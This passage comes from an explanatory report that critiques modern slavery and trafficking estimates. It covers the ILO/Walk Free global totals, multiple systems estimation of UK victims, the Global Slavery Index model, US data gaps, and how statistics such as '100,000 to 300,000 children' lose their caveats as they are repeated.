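The same exercise also tests the model. For each surveyed country, the producers compared the survey result with the model's prediction from the other 67. The typical error was 99,300 adults, or 94 per cent of the average country's figure, so a prediction for a single country is nearly useless. Replacing one survey with a prediction typically changed the world total by 198,300, or 1.2 per cent. The producers concluded that the models were "reasonably adequate for global estimation, but highly inaccurate for country estimation".

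The 1.2 per cent reassures less than it seems to. Each round of the test keeps 67 of the 68 surveys, so the total could hardly have moved much. Taking one pupil out of a class of 68 barely changes the average mark either, but this does not mean that another class would have the same average. Statisticians call the technique the jackknife, and its standard formula scales the result up to allow for the overlap:

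standard error = √(n − 1) × typical change when one country is left out

For 68 countries this is √67 × 198,300, or about 1.6 million. The interval would then run from roughly 12.8 to 19.2 million, eight times as wide as the published one. The producers state that they used a jackknife method, but their standard error of 198,000 is the same as the unscaled change, so they appear to have omitted this step. (The formula assumes that the surveyed countries resemble a random sample, which they do not, so the wider interval is only approximate.)

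Researchers can run even a correctly scaled test only on countries where a survey was possible, so it cannot measure errors in the rest. Errors for individual countries cancel in the total if some are too high and others too low, but not if countries at war or closed to pollsters differ from the rest in the same direction. China is also too large for its error to disappear in the total. It has about 1.1 billion adults, and at the estimated world rate of 2.95 per thousand, about 3.3 million of them would be in forced labour. If that prediction were wrong by 94 per cent, the world total would change by 3 million.

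### Two sets of figures that do not agree

The evaluation chapter contains two numerical inconsistencies. One is in the comparison with the previous edition, where the producers divide the increase in adult forced labour into three parts.

| Part of the increase | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change of method | 15,754,000 − 15,232,000 | 522,000 |
| More countries surveyed | 16,017,000 − 15,754,000 | 263,000 |
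| Real change | 15,232,000 − 12,995,000 | 2,237,000 (printed as 2,737,000) |
| Whole increase | 16,017,000 − 12,995,000 | 3,022,000 |

The printed figure for the real change, 2,737,000, is too high by 500,000. The three parts add up to the whole increase only if the real change is 2,237,000, so one digit was almost certainly mistyped. The error matters a little, because the correct figure is a rise of 17 per cent and the printed one is a rise of 21 per cent.

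The other inconsistency, in the figures for forced marriage, is harder to explain. The chapter gives a standard error of 521,000, which implies an interval of 21.0 to 23.0 million, but the printed interval is 19.1 to 24.9 million, which would need a standard error of about 1.5 million. The interval for the rate per thousand people is too wide in the same proportion, so a single mistyped digit cannot be the cause. Perhaps the producers used a different method for the interval without saying so, or the standard error is wrong. They do not appear to have published a correction or explanation for either inconsistency. Until they do, the wider interval is safer to quote, although it leaves out the same sources of error as the interval for forced labour.

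### Did modern slavery rise from 40 to 50 million?

In September 2022, ILO, Walk Free and IOM announced their new estimate and said that 10 million more people were in modern slavery in 2021 than in 2016. Campaigners repeated the claim. Anti-Slavery International's *The Global Estimates*, for example, took the figure to show that modern slavery was "still on the rise". The report presenting the estimate was a little more careful. It called the 9.3 million difference "a simple comparison", but maintained that changes of method did not affect overall comparability. Three years later, the producers wrote that the forced labour estimates in the two editions were "not truly comparable" and that comparison over time was "somewhat hazardous".

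The producers tried to make a fair comparison by recalculating the new estimates with the previous method, for only the countries in the previous edition. In this matched sample, adult forced labour rose from 13.0 to 15.2 million, and forced marriage rose from 15.4 to 16.7 million, not to the published 22.0 million. About 5.3 million of the 6.6 million increase in forced marriage therefore came from surveying more countries. Together, the two components rose by 3.4 million in the matched sample, compared with 9.6 million in the published figures. The producers take this as some support for a real increase. It is the best evidence of one, though matching cannot correct for everything that changed.

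Interviewers asked different questions in the earlier and later surveys. According to the ILO and Walk Free Foundation, the earlier questionnaire had three main questions about being forced to work, plus up to three more in some countries, while the later one had twelve. People generally report more when interviewers prompt them with more situations. In the earlier surveys, about 7 respondents per thousand said they had been in forced labour themselves within the past five years, compared with 15.6 in the later ones. It is hard to believe that forced labour itself doubled in so short a time.

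Another change may instead make the increase look smaller than it was. Of the 2,672 people the earlier surveys identified as ever having been in forced labour, 768 had no identified relationship to the respondent, because the respondent refused to answer or did not know. The later surveys had only seven such cases among 2,990. If many of the 768 were not genuine cases of forced labour, the earlier estimate was too high and the true increase was larger. The researchers also recorded people as female when the respondent did not give their sex, which makes comparisons between men and women doubtful too.

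The matched sample does not cover commercial sexual exploitation, for which the estimate rose from 4.8 to 6.3 million people. Both numbers depend on the odds from victim records, which changed greatly between editions. *Improving the estimate of trafficking in human beings and modern slavery* reports that the odds for boys went from 0.015 to 1.359. Applying the old odds for all four groups to the current figures for other forced labour gives about 2.8 million people, which would turn an apparent increase of 1.5 million into a decrease of 2 million.

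Seymour and Silverman think it would be "rash" to see a definite increase or decrease, and regard the totals as order-of-magnitude figures. They suggest that greater public awareness may explain part of the rise in the estimates, since people who have heard of modern slavery are more likely to recognise it in their own lives and report it. The Conversation's *UN slavery estimate raises question* objected that outsiders could not replicate either estimate because the data were not public. The 2025 volume has since provided the list of forced labour survey countries and the coefficients for the victim records, but not the survey responses.

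Fortune, in *Fighting slavery remains a global challenge, whatever the numbers say*, reasonably defends changing totals. Health authorities revise their figures for people living with HIV as information improves, and modern slavery involves millions of people whichever number is right. But such a revision is not evidence of a trend. Modern slavery may well have increased somewhat, if only because the world's population grew, but the published rate of forced labour hardly moved, from 3.4 to 3.5 per thousand people. It is accurate to say that the estimate rose from 40.3 to 49.6 million, but the evidence does not establish that modern slavery itself increased.

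### Mügge's four objections

Daniel Mügge, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, made a wider critique of the 2017 edition in *40.3 million slaves?* (2017). The ILO had presented its figures as a benchmark for the UN's goal of ending modern slavery. Mügge argued that a benchmark should meet a higher standard than a number meant to attract attention, because governments may adopt policies that improve their score. He supported the campaign against slavery, and his four objections were to the measurement.

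Mügge objected that surveys in 48 countries were too thin a basis for a world total. The producers had admitted "critical gaps" in their data for the Arab States, but still published a figure for the region and included it in the total. He would have left such places blank on the map. Later results support him on this example. After the producers added surveys on forced marriage in four Gulf countries, their estimate for the Arab States rose from 3.3 to 10.1 people in modern slavery per thousand, and the region moved from second lowest of the five to highest. Blank spaces work on a map, but leaving a country out of a world total amounts to counting nobody there, which is surely a worse guess than the regional average, unless the producers present the total as covering only the surveyed countries.

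Mügge also criticized the regional averages, asking what Canada and Colombia, or Uzbekistan and Germany, have in common that makes their average informative. The 2022 edition kept the same regions, and the producers have no good justification for them beyond convention. A section heading in the 2017 report named Africa as the region with the highest prevalence, but in the next edition Africa had the second lowest.

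Mügge's objection to the definition of forced labour is more philosophical. Almost everyone has to work or go hungry, so he asks when work becomes involuntary, and whether a person who cannot leave a job because of a bank loan is in debt bondage. By drawing a line around "modern slavery", the estimates may also make the exploitation outside it look acceptable. He compares this to gross domestic product, which statisticians never designed as a measure of well-being but politicians treat as one. His argument is partly based on a mistake, because he describes forced labour as work that is involuntary or under threat of a penalty, while the ILO requires both. Correcting the mistake clarifies the definition but does not settle whether it is too narrow, and a reader who thinks it is will find the total too low.

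### Whether forced marriage belongs in the total

Mügge's remaining objection is to adding forced marriage to forced labour. He accepts that people in both situations are unfree, but argues that they became so for different reasons and need different kinds of help, so he recommends two separate reports. Combining the two also changes how regions compare. Africa had the highest rate of modern slavery in the 2017 edition mainly because of forced marriage. For forced labour alone, Asia and the Pacific had a higher rate than Africa, as did Europe and Central Asia.

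Others shared his doubts. Guilbert (2017), in *Could new slavery numbers complicate efforts to end the global crime?*, reported for Reuters that Joel Quirk, a political scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, saw several distinct problems "uneasily thrown together". Quirk also suspected that the joint total was a political compromise between the ILO's lower figure and Walk Free's higher one, but offered no evidence beyond the numbers. Kevin Bales, who worked on the estimate, attributed the difference to a more comprehensive method. Jessie Brunner, a researcher at Stanford, worried about the effect on public understanding. Campaigners had spent years explaining that slavery was not only the sexual exploitation of women and girls, and including forced marriage had raised the share of women and girls to about three in four.

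The experts behind the figure replied that many women and girls in forced marriages had been abducted, raped and treated as property, which could amount to sexual slavery. A 1956 UN convention provides a legal basis as well. Its list of practices similar to slavery includes marriages in which a family gives a woman away for payment and she has no right to refuse. ILO, Walk Free and IOM also found that forced marriage brings a greater risk of forced labour, both inside and outside the home.

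These are good reasons to measure forced marriage, but they do not show that it should be added to forced labour. The 1956 definition of servile marriage is narrower than the survey question, which covers force and consent but not payment or ownership. Men are difficult to classify because, as Mügge pointed out, custom may force a man into a marriage in which he then exploits his wife. The 2022 edition counts 7.1 million men and boys in forced marriages, nearly a third of the forced marriage total, but the survey establishes only that they did not consent. Since the producers publish the two components separately, anyone who rejects the combination can use the figure of 27.6 million for forced labour.

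### A proposal that raises the total to 65 million

Sylvia Walby and Brian Francis accept the general method but reject the IOM victim records used to estimate commercial sexual exploitation. They argue that the IOM mostly assists people who need help to migrate or return home, so its records miss victims exploited in their own country. In *Improving the estimate of trafficking in human beings and modern slavery* (*Social Indicators Research*), they instead use records that governments send to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). The data they use cover 22,852 victims detected in 106 countries in 2018.

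For women, the substitution raises the odds of sexual exploitation relative to other forced labour from 0.77 to 3.35, which raises the estimated number of women in sexual exploitation from 4.1 to 17.9 million. The estimate for all commercial sexual exploitation rises from 6.3 to 22.0 million. The estimate for all modern slavery rises from 49.6 to 65.3 million, which would mean that more than one in every hundred women and girls in the world is in modern slavery.

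The UNODC records cover more countries and a wider range of victims than the records they replace, but they have the same basic weakness of including only victims whom someone found. Victims of sexual exploitation fell from 88 per cent of those in the UNODC data around 2003 to 60 per cent in 2018 and 50 per cent in 2020. Such a long decline more likely reflects changes in what the authorities looked for than changes in the crime itself. If so, odds from 2018 may still be too high. Walby and Francis call their estimates "experimental and tentative". The comparison is more useful as a measure of uncertainty than as a new total, because replacing the records changes the headline figure by nearly 16 million while the survey answers stay the same.

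### Reasons the total may be too low

The producers have often described their figures as conservative, for several reasons. Gallup did not survey countries in serious conflict, where the breakdown of law probably makes forced labour and forced marriage more common. Within surveyed countries, it left out areas too dangerous for interviewers. The samples also excluded displacement camps, informal settlements, and people in orphanages, care homes, psychiatric institutions, drug rehabilitation centres and migrant detention. Respondents could mention a relative in one of these places, but only if they knew what was happening there.

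The size of this undercount depends on how much the missing people's rate of modern slavery differs from everyone else's. Researchers multiply a rate by a country's whole population, so people outside the survey are counted at the same rate as everyone else. Suppose that 100 million people live in places the surveys miss and that their true rate is ten times the world average of 6.4 per thousand. The estimate would include 0.64 million of them instead of 6.4 million, and the total would be too low by about 5.8 million. The 100 million and the tenfold rate are invented, but the example shows that it takes quite extreme assumptions to raise the total by more than a tenth in this way.

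Forgetting and shame probably lower the figure further, especially when people answer for relatives. Mügge nevertheless questioned how the producers could be sure that their forced marriage estimate was conservative when they also said its measurement was at an early stage. His doubt is reasonable, because people may exaggerate their own experience or place an old episode within the past five years, and the rule that counts refusals as cases can only add to the total. The arguments for an undercount are mostly about people the surveys never reached, while those for an overcount are mostly about how researchers interpreted the answers. No one has measured both effects on the same scale, so the evidence doesn't support describing the figure as either "at least" or "at most" 50 million.

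## Why estimates for one country can differ tenfold

Reputable sources give at least three very different numbers for modern slavery in the United Kingdom. The Home Office, the country's interior ministry, published an estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 victims in 2014. Walk Free's Global Slavery Index for 2023 estimates 122,000, or 1.8 per thousand people. Police forces, charities and other bodies referred over 23,000 potential victims to the authorities in 2025, nearly twice the upper end of the Home Office's estimate of all victims.

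These three numbers measure different things, so their disagreement doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. All three may still be poor guides to the true total.

| Figure | What it is | Period | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 13,000 | Estimate from overlapping lists of known cases | The year 2013 | Potential victims of the kinds that agencies were then recording |
| 122,000 | Estimate from surveys and a statistical model | Any given day in 2021 | People in forced labour or forced marriage |
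| Over 23,000 | Count of referrals | The year 2025 | People whom an official or charity worker suspected of being victims |

A count from 2025 does not show that an estimate for 2013 was wrong, especially as the authorities now look for more kinds of exploitation. It does not show that the Index is wrong either, since an estimate that includes hidden cases should exceed a count of known ones. The Index also covers forced marriage, which the agencies' lists were not designed to include. The difference between a figure for a year and the Index's figure for one day does not explain why the Index is higher, because more people are in modern slavery at some point in a year than on any one day.

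None of the three is an estimate of human trafficking specifically. According to the University of Nottingham's *Evidence submission Home Affairs Committee inquiry into human trafficking*, the UK had no prevalence estimate for trafficking as of 2023, so anyone looking for one has to use an estimate of something else.

### What referrals measure

The referrals go to the National Referral Mechanism. Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery and Multiple Systems Estimation*, describes it as a framework for identifying, protecting and supporting victims of trafficking. Its statistics include people whose cases the authorities later reject and people exploited in another country. They leave out victims nobody has found and many who refuse a referral. People refuse because they fear detention or deportation, distrust the authorities, do not see themselves as victims, or doubt that the system will help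 them.

The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025), a review that researchers at the University of Nottingham wrote for the public official responsible for the issue, reports that referrals rose from 552 in 2009 to 19,125 in 2024. Modern slavery can hardly have grown 35-fold in fifteen years. The review suggests that there are more victims, that the authorities have become better at finding them, or both. Referrals are therefore a good measure of how many people the system has to deal with, but a poor one of how many victims there are or whether the number is rising. (Counts of calls to trafficking helplines, which writers sometimes quote as prevalence, have the same weakness.)

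### Estimating a total from overlapping lists

The Home Office figure comes from multiple systems estimation, which infers the size of a hidden population from the overlap between lists of known cases. Biologists use the same idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose the police have a list of 200 victims and a charity has a list of 150, and 30 names are on both. The police know 30 of the charity's 150 people, or one in five. If the charity's clients are no more and no less likely than other victims to be known to the police, then the police know one in five of all victims. Their 200 names are a fifth of the total, which must be 1,000:

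total = names on list A × names on list B ÷ names on both lists

200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 320 different people, so the other 680 are on neither.

Suppose that the charity often passes its cases to the police, so the lists share 60 names. The formula then gives 200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500, even if there are still 1,000 victims. If instead the police mostly raid brothels and the charity mostly visits farms, the lists may share only 15 names, and the estimate rises to 2,000. With only two lists, researchers cannot tell from the names which situation is the real one.

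The statistician John Whitehead gives an example in *Discussion of The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption*, using lists of casualties in the Kosovo war. One list has 1,528 names, another has 685, and 108 people are on both, which gives an estimate of 9,691 casualties (95 per cent confidence interval 8,074 to 11,308). Adding two more lists and using a different assumption about how the lists are related gives 16,942 (5,304 to 28,580). Each estimate depends on an assumption that researchers cannot test with the data, and Whitehead thinks they should often have the courage to publish no estimate at all.

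### The 2014 study

Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, produced the British estimate from lists of potential victims in 2013. He later wrote it up with Kevin Bales, who also worked on the Global Slavery Index, and Olivia Hesketh. The version critics have studied most closely used five lists, covering 2,744 people, from government organisations, the general public, local authorities, non-governmental organisations, and the police together with the National Crime Agency.

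| Number of lists the person was on | People |
|---|---|
| One | 2,523 |
| Two | 214 |
| Three | 6 |
| Four | 1 |
| None | Unknown |

Only 221 people were on more than one list, and the estimate of how many people were on none of the lists depends on how those 221 were spread across them. Five lists can combine in 31 ways, and 13 of these combinations had nobody in them. For example, no one was on both the local authorities' list and the general public's.

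With more than two lists, researchers no longer need to assume that every list is independent of the others. The model has one term for each list, which reflects how many people it catches, and can have another for each pair of lists that share more or fewer names than chance would produce. The researchers started with none of the ten possible pairs and repeatedly added the one that most improved the model's fit to the data, stopping when the next pair's effect was not statistically significant. The final model included six pairs and gave an estimate of 11,313 people, with a 95 per cent interval of 9,889 to 13,063. Five other versions, with different sets of lists, gave similar answers, and the published range of 10,000 to 13,000 summarises them all.

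### Whitehead and colleagues' criticism

Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) object in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* that this procedure uses the data to choose a model and then calculates the interval as if the researchers had chosen it in advance. This makes the interval too narrow. When they kept all ten pairs in the model, the estimate was almost the same, at 11,233, but the interval ran from 6,155 to 20,761.

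They then tested the 2014 procedure on 10,000 simulated sets of lists that resembled the British ones, each with a true hidden population of 8,432. Its 95 per cent intervals contained the true number only 39 per cent of the time, and its average estimate was 12,193. The model with all ten pairs produced intervals that contained the true number 94 per cent of the time, and its average estimate was 8,807.

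Their other objection is harder to answer. The 2014 model assumes that the link between any two lists is equally strong whether or not a third agency knows the person. For instance, if charity clients on the police list are especially likely to be on the government list too, the same must be true of people no charity has met. Statisticians call a departure from this rule a three-way interaction. The British data are too sparse to test for such interactions reliably, and nobody can check the rule for the people the method is meant to count, because they are on no list.

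Whitehead and colleagues started with all three-way interactions and discarded those that did not improve the model enough. Two remained, and the resulting estimate was 5,552, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485. Researchers commonly use both ways of choosing a model, yet one total is half the other and the intervals do not overlap. The critics conclude that multiple systems estimation is unsuitable for modern slavery. They propose tracking the "light number", the number of people agencies have recorded, and adjusting it for known changes in detection. The growth in UK referrals since 2009 suggests that this adjustment would also be very difficult.

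Dutch researchers had already encountered a similar problem with estimates for 2014. One application of the method to the Netherlands gave 17,812 potential victims (interval 14,026 to 23,874). A later one, using an extended model, gave 7,840 (interval 7,040 to 8,450).

### The reply and Silverman's later view

Bales and other researchers who use the method defended it in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020). According to the critics' reply, *Whitehead et al. Response to "Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation"* (2020), the defenders argued that the method is widely accepted, that choosing a simpler model is normal practice, and that the criticism would disqualify the whole field of statistical modelling. They also thought the simulation was unfair, because its artificial data contained links between the four pairs of lists that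 the 2014 study had found unconnected. Whitehead and colleagues replied that a sound method should work whatever the truth is.

The critics have the stronger argument about the interval. They cite work by two of the method's developers, Silverman and Kyle Vincent, who with a co-author found that uncorrected intervals contained the true value in only 61 per cent of cases in one test. The same team developed a correction, which modestly widens the British interval to between 9,300 and 14,300. In the one example they tested, corrected intervals contained the true value 90 per cent of the time. But the correction does not address three-way interactions. Whitehead and colleagues admit that they do not know how to explain these to non-statisticians, and ask how anyone can then judge whether it is reasonable to ignore them.

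The two sides may disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. In *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery*, Silverman reported that a few of the models he could have chosen give quite different totals, and that another fitting method might have selected one of them. In March 2020 the Office for National Statistics, the UK's statistical agency, advised against repeating the method. It called the 2014 data and method the best available at the time, but cited changes in the data sources, the dependence on administrative records and problems with the statistical model.

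Seymour and Silverman have since written that people now recognise the 2014 figure as "a substantial underestimate". They do not argue the point there, but it has plausible explanations. When agencies routinely pass cases to each other, their lists overlap more. Unless the model fully corrects for this, the extra overlap lowers the estimate, as in the example with 60 shared names. Overlap also provides little information about people who had almost no chance of being on any list in 2013, such as victims no agency would then have recognised. According to the Commissioner's review, the cases behind the estimate mainly involved foreign women in sex trafficking. By 2017 the Home Office distinguished 17 types of modern slavery offence.

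Silverman therefore believes the figure of 10,000 to 13,000 was much too low, while the critics' alternative model gives a number half as large. The critics offer this number only to show that a reasonable choice of model can halve the result, not as the true total. The original figure is best treated as a historical estimate for 2013.

### How the Index produces a figure for every country

Walk Free's own figures for the UK have also differed more than tenfold. The Index gave 8,300 people in 2014, 13,000 in 2016, 136,000 in 2018 and 122,000 in 2023. The Commissioner's review warns against comparing editions because the methods changed. When an Australian parliamentary committee asked how Walk Free had arrived at the 2016 figure, Walk Free Foundation's *Answers to questions on notice* (2017) enclosed the article by Bales, Hesketh and Silverman. The 2016 Index and the Home Office agreed because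 they used the same study.

The current method starts from the surveys behind the Global Estimates. These are too small to measure a rate for one country on their own. At 1.8 per thousand, a sample of 1,000 people would contain about two who were in modern slavery on the day of the interview. Walk Free therefore uses a hierarchical Bayesian model, which combines the survey answers from all countries and lets each country's estimate borrow information from the others. The model gives every person a probability of being in modern slavery:

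log odds for a person = baseline + effects of personal characteristics + effects of the country's vulnerability scores

Personal characteristics include age, sex, education, employment and whether the person has enough money for food. The vulnerability scores summarise 23 variables in five groups: governance problems, lack of basic needs, inequality, disenfranchised groups and the effects of conflict. Adding up the probability that each person in a country is in modern slavery gives the country's estimated total.

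Seymour and Silverman examined the model by comparing the UK with Germany, a country with similar demographics, and with the Philippines.

| | Germany | UK | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 12.8 | 12.3 | 55.3 |
| Lack of basic needs | 21.5 | 25.1 | 53.5 |
| Inequality | 25.5 | 27.6 | 58.3 |
| Disenfranchised groups | 18.4 | 30.2 | 60.2 |
| Effects of conflict | 35.4 | 34.2 | 70.3 |
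| Estimated prevalence per thousand | 0.6 | 1.8 | 7.8 |

Higher scores mean greater vulnerability. The UK and Germany are nearly level on four of the five scores, but the UK's estimated prevalence is three times as high. The difference seems to come largely from the fifth score, for disenfranchised groups, which combines three variables. The UK does slightly better than Germany on social acceptance of LGBTI people. The data on whether people think employers should favour their own nationals are not public. The UK scores lower than Germany on the third variable, equality between social groups in political power and civil liberties (0.643 out of 1, against 0.933).

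The political equality variable comes from a research institute that asks experts on each country for their opinions. Much of the gap between the British and German slavery estimates may therefore depend on how experts rated political equality in each country. The British survey answers may also have raised the UK figure, but Seymour and Silverman could not check this because Walk Free has not published the answers.

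Walk Free did not publish uncertainty ranges for the 2023 country estimates, so the two statisticians approximated them from the previous version of the model, where the standard deviation of a country's estimate averaged 68 per cent of the estimate. Applying this to the 2023 figures gives 95 per cent intervals of about 0.4 to 4 per thousand for the UK, 0.15 to 1.7 for Germany, and 2 to 22 for the Philippines. The UK's upper limit looks like a slip, since the same calculation gives almost 5. It is fairly safe to say that the Philippines has a higher rate than Germany, but not that the UK does.

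For the UK, the interval corresponds to roughly 27,000 to 270,000 people. The Home Office's estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 falls below this range, so the model's published uncertainty cannot by itself explain the gap between the two estimates. The interval also leaves out errors in the survey answers, the experts' opinions and the choice of variables. Seymour and Silverman regard the country figures as indications of the order of magnitude and advise great care in comparing countries. The Global Estimates use a simpler model and report that its typical error for a single country is 94 per cent of the average country's figure.

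### Showing risk and estimating prevalence

Silverman had already criticised the 2018 version of the model in the *Symposium* (2019), a debate organised by Delta 8.7, a United Nations University project. He accepted that the model identifies real risk factors, such as poverty, and that this helps governments decide where to direct their efforts. But even a strong association between a risk factor and modern slavery isn't enough to establish how much modern slavery a particular country has.

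He supported this with the model's results for the surveyed countries, where readers can compare its predictions with the survey rates. Without one extreme case, the correlation was about 0.97, but it was high because rates differ so much between countries. Individual predictions still typically missed by 0.2 percentage points, so a country with a predicted rate of 0.5 per cent could plausibly have had anything from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent. None of the surveys behind that version took place in Western Europe, North America or the richer parts of Asia, so the figures for those regions were even less certain.

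Jacqueline Joudo Larsen of Walk Free and Pablo Diego-Rosell of Gallup, who built the model, replied that it was the best possible with the available data. They argued that prevalence estimates attract the attention of governments and funders even at an early stage, and that better data would improve the estimates. Silverman had asked them to release the data. They said they had shared everything with an independent statistician, but that publishing it required the agreement of several partners and the trust of governments.

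Their defence of the figure for the United States is less convincing. The model estimated that 0.51 per cent of the population, or about 1.7 million people, was in modern slavery. The range ran from below zero to about 4 million, and they considered it a substantial improvement to know that the number "could be as high as 4 million". But the lower end matters just as much, and it is impossible because a country cannot have a negative number of victims. Seymour and Silverman later recalculated the range with a more suitable formula and got 0.4 to 4.5 million. The top is still eleven times the bottom, so the range is useful mainly as a warning against quoting the number in the middle.

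Silverman's position has softened. In 2019 he called it poor statistical practice to publish an estimate without its accuracy. In the later article with Seymour, he suggests that statisticians should perhaps reconsider whether error ranges are always necessary, since a single figure "with all the supporting discussion" can serve as a call for action. That argument is reasonable for a long report, but not for a one-line answer from an AI assistant, which leaves out the supporting discussion.

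### The United States has no official estimate

The United States government does not publish a competing number. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Human Trafficking Data Collection Activities, 2025* (2026) states that none of the data the agency now collects can be used to estimate how common human trafficking is in the country. The agency's figures cover cases that reached the authorities. It estimates that police knew of 2,950 trafficking incidents in 2022, involving 3,570 victimisations, and that 81 per cent of the incidents concerned sex trafficking. In the 2023 fiscal year, investigators referred 2,329 suspects to federal prosecutors, and federal courts convicted 1,008 defendants.

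The 2018 model's estimate of 1.7 million is nearly 500 times the number of victimisations known to police. Part of the difference arises because the model covers forced labour and forced marriage whether or not trafficking was involved. Nobody knows how much of the rest is undetected crime and how much is error in the model. An assistant greatly understates the problem if it gives the police figure as the number of victims in the country. If it presents the model's figure as an official statistic, it credits the government with an estimate the government says it cannot make.

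The agency is looking for a way to produce one. It commissioned Abt Global's *Human Trafficking Prevalence Estimation Feasibility Study*, which recommends a pilot and favors capture-recapture methods, which include multiple systems estimation.

### The Commissioner's review of methods

The UK review came to a similar conclusion. Its researchers examined 46 prevalence studies from around the world and found no single best method. They recommend surveys for particular offences and groups of people, and multiple systems estimation, repeated every three years, for modern slavery as a whole. They call multiple systems estimation the "most cost-efficient and least-biased" option. Five years earlier, the national statistical agency had advised against repeating it. The review comes from the university's Rights Lab, where Silverman has also held a post, so it is not an outsider's assessment. But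 it does set out the method's assumptions and how real cases violate them.

The reviewers also include a fifth UK estimate, of 99,469 people in 2018, though giving the total to five exact digits is clearly false precision. Analysts used software to search West Midlands Police's log records, then scaled the result up to the whole country. The estimate is close to the Index figures but only weakly supports them, because the West Midlands may not be typical of the UK and the two methods cover different things.

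Survivors who advise the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's reviewers at first called more estimates "redundant", since survivors already know what happened to them, and worried that research would take money away from support. They became less sceptical after trying out the methods in a workshop. Many people who use such figures know little about where they come from. When the reviewers asked officials, charities and other interested groups whether they understood multiple systems estimation, one method of producing them, 42 of the 68 who answered said they did not.

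A new British estimate would first require a change in record-keeping. When several organisations refer the same person, the Home Office merges the referrals into one record, which loses the information about overlap that the method needs. The reviewers want it to keep the referrals separate and to add records from local authorities on victims who refused to be referred. Whitehead and colleagues predicted that repeating the exercise regularly would make the lists less independent, because agencies that learn how their lists differ will start to cooperate and share more cases.

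## How figures lose their source and their caveats

A number in a methods report comes with an error range, a definition, a year and the name of its producer. Writers who quote the number tend to drop these details, roughly in that order. *Sex Trafficking of Minors* (Finkelhor, Vaquerano and Stranski, 2008) calls it the "Woozle effect" when one writer publishes a weak estimate with caveats and others cite it without them. The name comes from a story in which Winnie-the-Pooh and Piglet follow their own footprints in circles and conclude that they are tracking a growing number of animals.

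### From a methods report to a broadcast

A figure can lose its original confidence interval before any journalist sees it. A survey estimated that 115,662 people from Ukraine had been trafficked, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 53,512 to 177,813. Walk Free's 2013 Index used this survey but gave a range of 110,000 to 120,000, as Guth, Anderson and colleagues (2014) point out in *Proper Methodology and Methods of Collecting and Analyzing Slavery Data*. The new range was about a twelfth as wide, and the Index did not explain how its researchers had calculated it.

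A figure can lose its definition, year and producer in a single sentence. CBN News' *With Traffickers Using AI to Target Kids, Anti-Traffickers Use New AI Tools* (2025), an item from an American Christian broadcaster, begins: "According to government statistics, nearly 50 million people are trafficked into modern slavery." The number is recognisably the 49.6 million of the Global Estimates, which covers forced labour and forced marriage whether or not the person was trafficked. That estimate is for a single day in 2021, but the broadcast uses the present tense and gives no year. "Trafficked into" also makes a count of everyone in modern slavery at one time sound like a count of new victims.

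No government produced the figure either. Crediting the wrong producer is probably the most harmful change, because a viewer who wanted to check the others would look in the wrong place.

Officials can also leave out the year of an estimate. In January 2022, US Vice President Kamala Harris described human trafficking as "a $150 billion business". A Washington Post column reproduced by Northeastern University (2022) traced this figure to a 2014 ILO estimate that nobody had updated.

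### 100,000 to 300,000 American children

The claim that 100,000 to 300,000 American children are victims of sex trafficking goes back mainly to Estes and Weiner (2001), in *The Commercial Sexual Exploitation of Children In the U.S., Canada and Mexico*. The two University of Pennsylvania researchers met more than 200 sexually exploited children and some 800 police officers and social workers in 17 American cities. But their best-known numbers estimate how many children were "at risk" of commercial sexual exploitation, not how many were victims. They listed 14 groups of children, estimated the size of each and assumed that a certain share of each group was at risk.

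| Group | Children "at risk" |
|---|---|
| Runaway, thrown-out and homeless children away from home for a week or more | 208,278 |
| Children aged 10 to 17 in the general population (about 0.25 per cent of them) | 72,621 |
| Children in public housing (1 per cent of them) | 4,447 |
| Female gang members and transgender street youth | 8,400 |
| Children who cross the border or live within driving distance of it | 31,829 |
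| Total | 325,575 |

Some children belong to several groups, so the researchers also gave totals reduced by 12 per cent (286,506) and 25 per cent (244,181). They stated that none of these totals was the actual number of cases. They expected the numbers to "decline sharply" once new data on runaways appeared, because early results suggested 30 to 40 per cent fewer runaway and thrown-out children than in 1988.

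Some of the later confusion comes from the report itself. These totals appear under the heading "Estimated Number of Sexually Exploited Children in the U.S.", and Estes and Weiner suggested that they might indicate a "plausible range" for the number of actual victims. That does not follow, because the number of children at risk is weak evidence of how many are exploited.

Most people who repeated the claim left out "at risk". The Village Voice's *Real Men Get Their Facts Straight* found "100,000 to 300,000" in dozens of newspapers and in a campaign by the actors Ashton Kutcher and Demi Moore, and reported that no newspaper had explained what the range meant. The lower end does not match any of the three totals, the smallest of which is 244,181. A list of facts in Eckleburg's *What We Love* cites the "US Bureau of Justice" for 100,000 to 300,000 "child prostitutes". The next item gives the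 figure 286,506 and correctly explains that these children are only at risk.

The number 300,000 is also older than the study. Finkelhor and colleagues trace it to Robin Lloyd, who used it in a 1976 book as a working figure for boys in prostitution. The president of the Odyssey Institute doubled it to include girls, doubled it again in the belief that only half of all cases were known, and doubled it once more to add 16- and 17-year-olds, which brought it to 2.4 million. In 1982 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for the US Congress, collected these numbers as examples of "general perception". The charity Children of the Night later cited the office as the source for a figure of 600,000 children.

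The same charity credited UNICEF with an estimate of 300,000. When the researchers asked about its statistics, its founder, Lois Lee, said she had once suggested to various agencies that about a third of runaways had some "brush" with prostitution, and that "UNICEF published it as their own". If her account is right, the UN statistic on her charity's website began as her own guess. An ILO textbook attributed the 300,000 figure to the US Department of Health and Human Services, which could not find any such estimate when asked.

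Finkelhor and colleagues published their correction in 2008. The Washington Post's fact checkers rejected even the "at risk" version in May 2015, according to a record in CIMPLE Explorer (2017), a database of fact checks. But an article in a peer-reviewed journal repeated the 326,000 figure without qualification in 2016. The correction, revised in November 2017, still describes the figures 100,000 and 300,000 as widely used.

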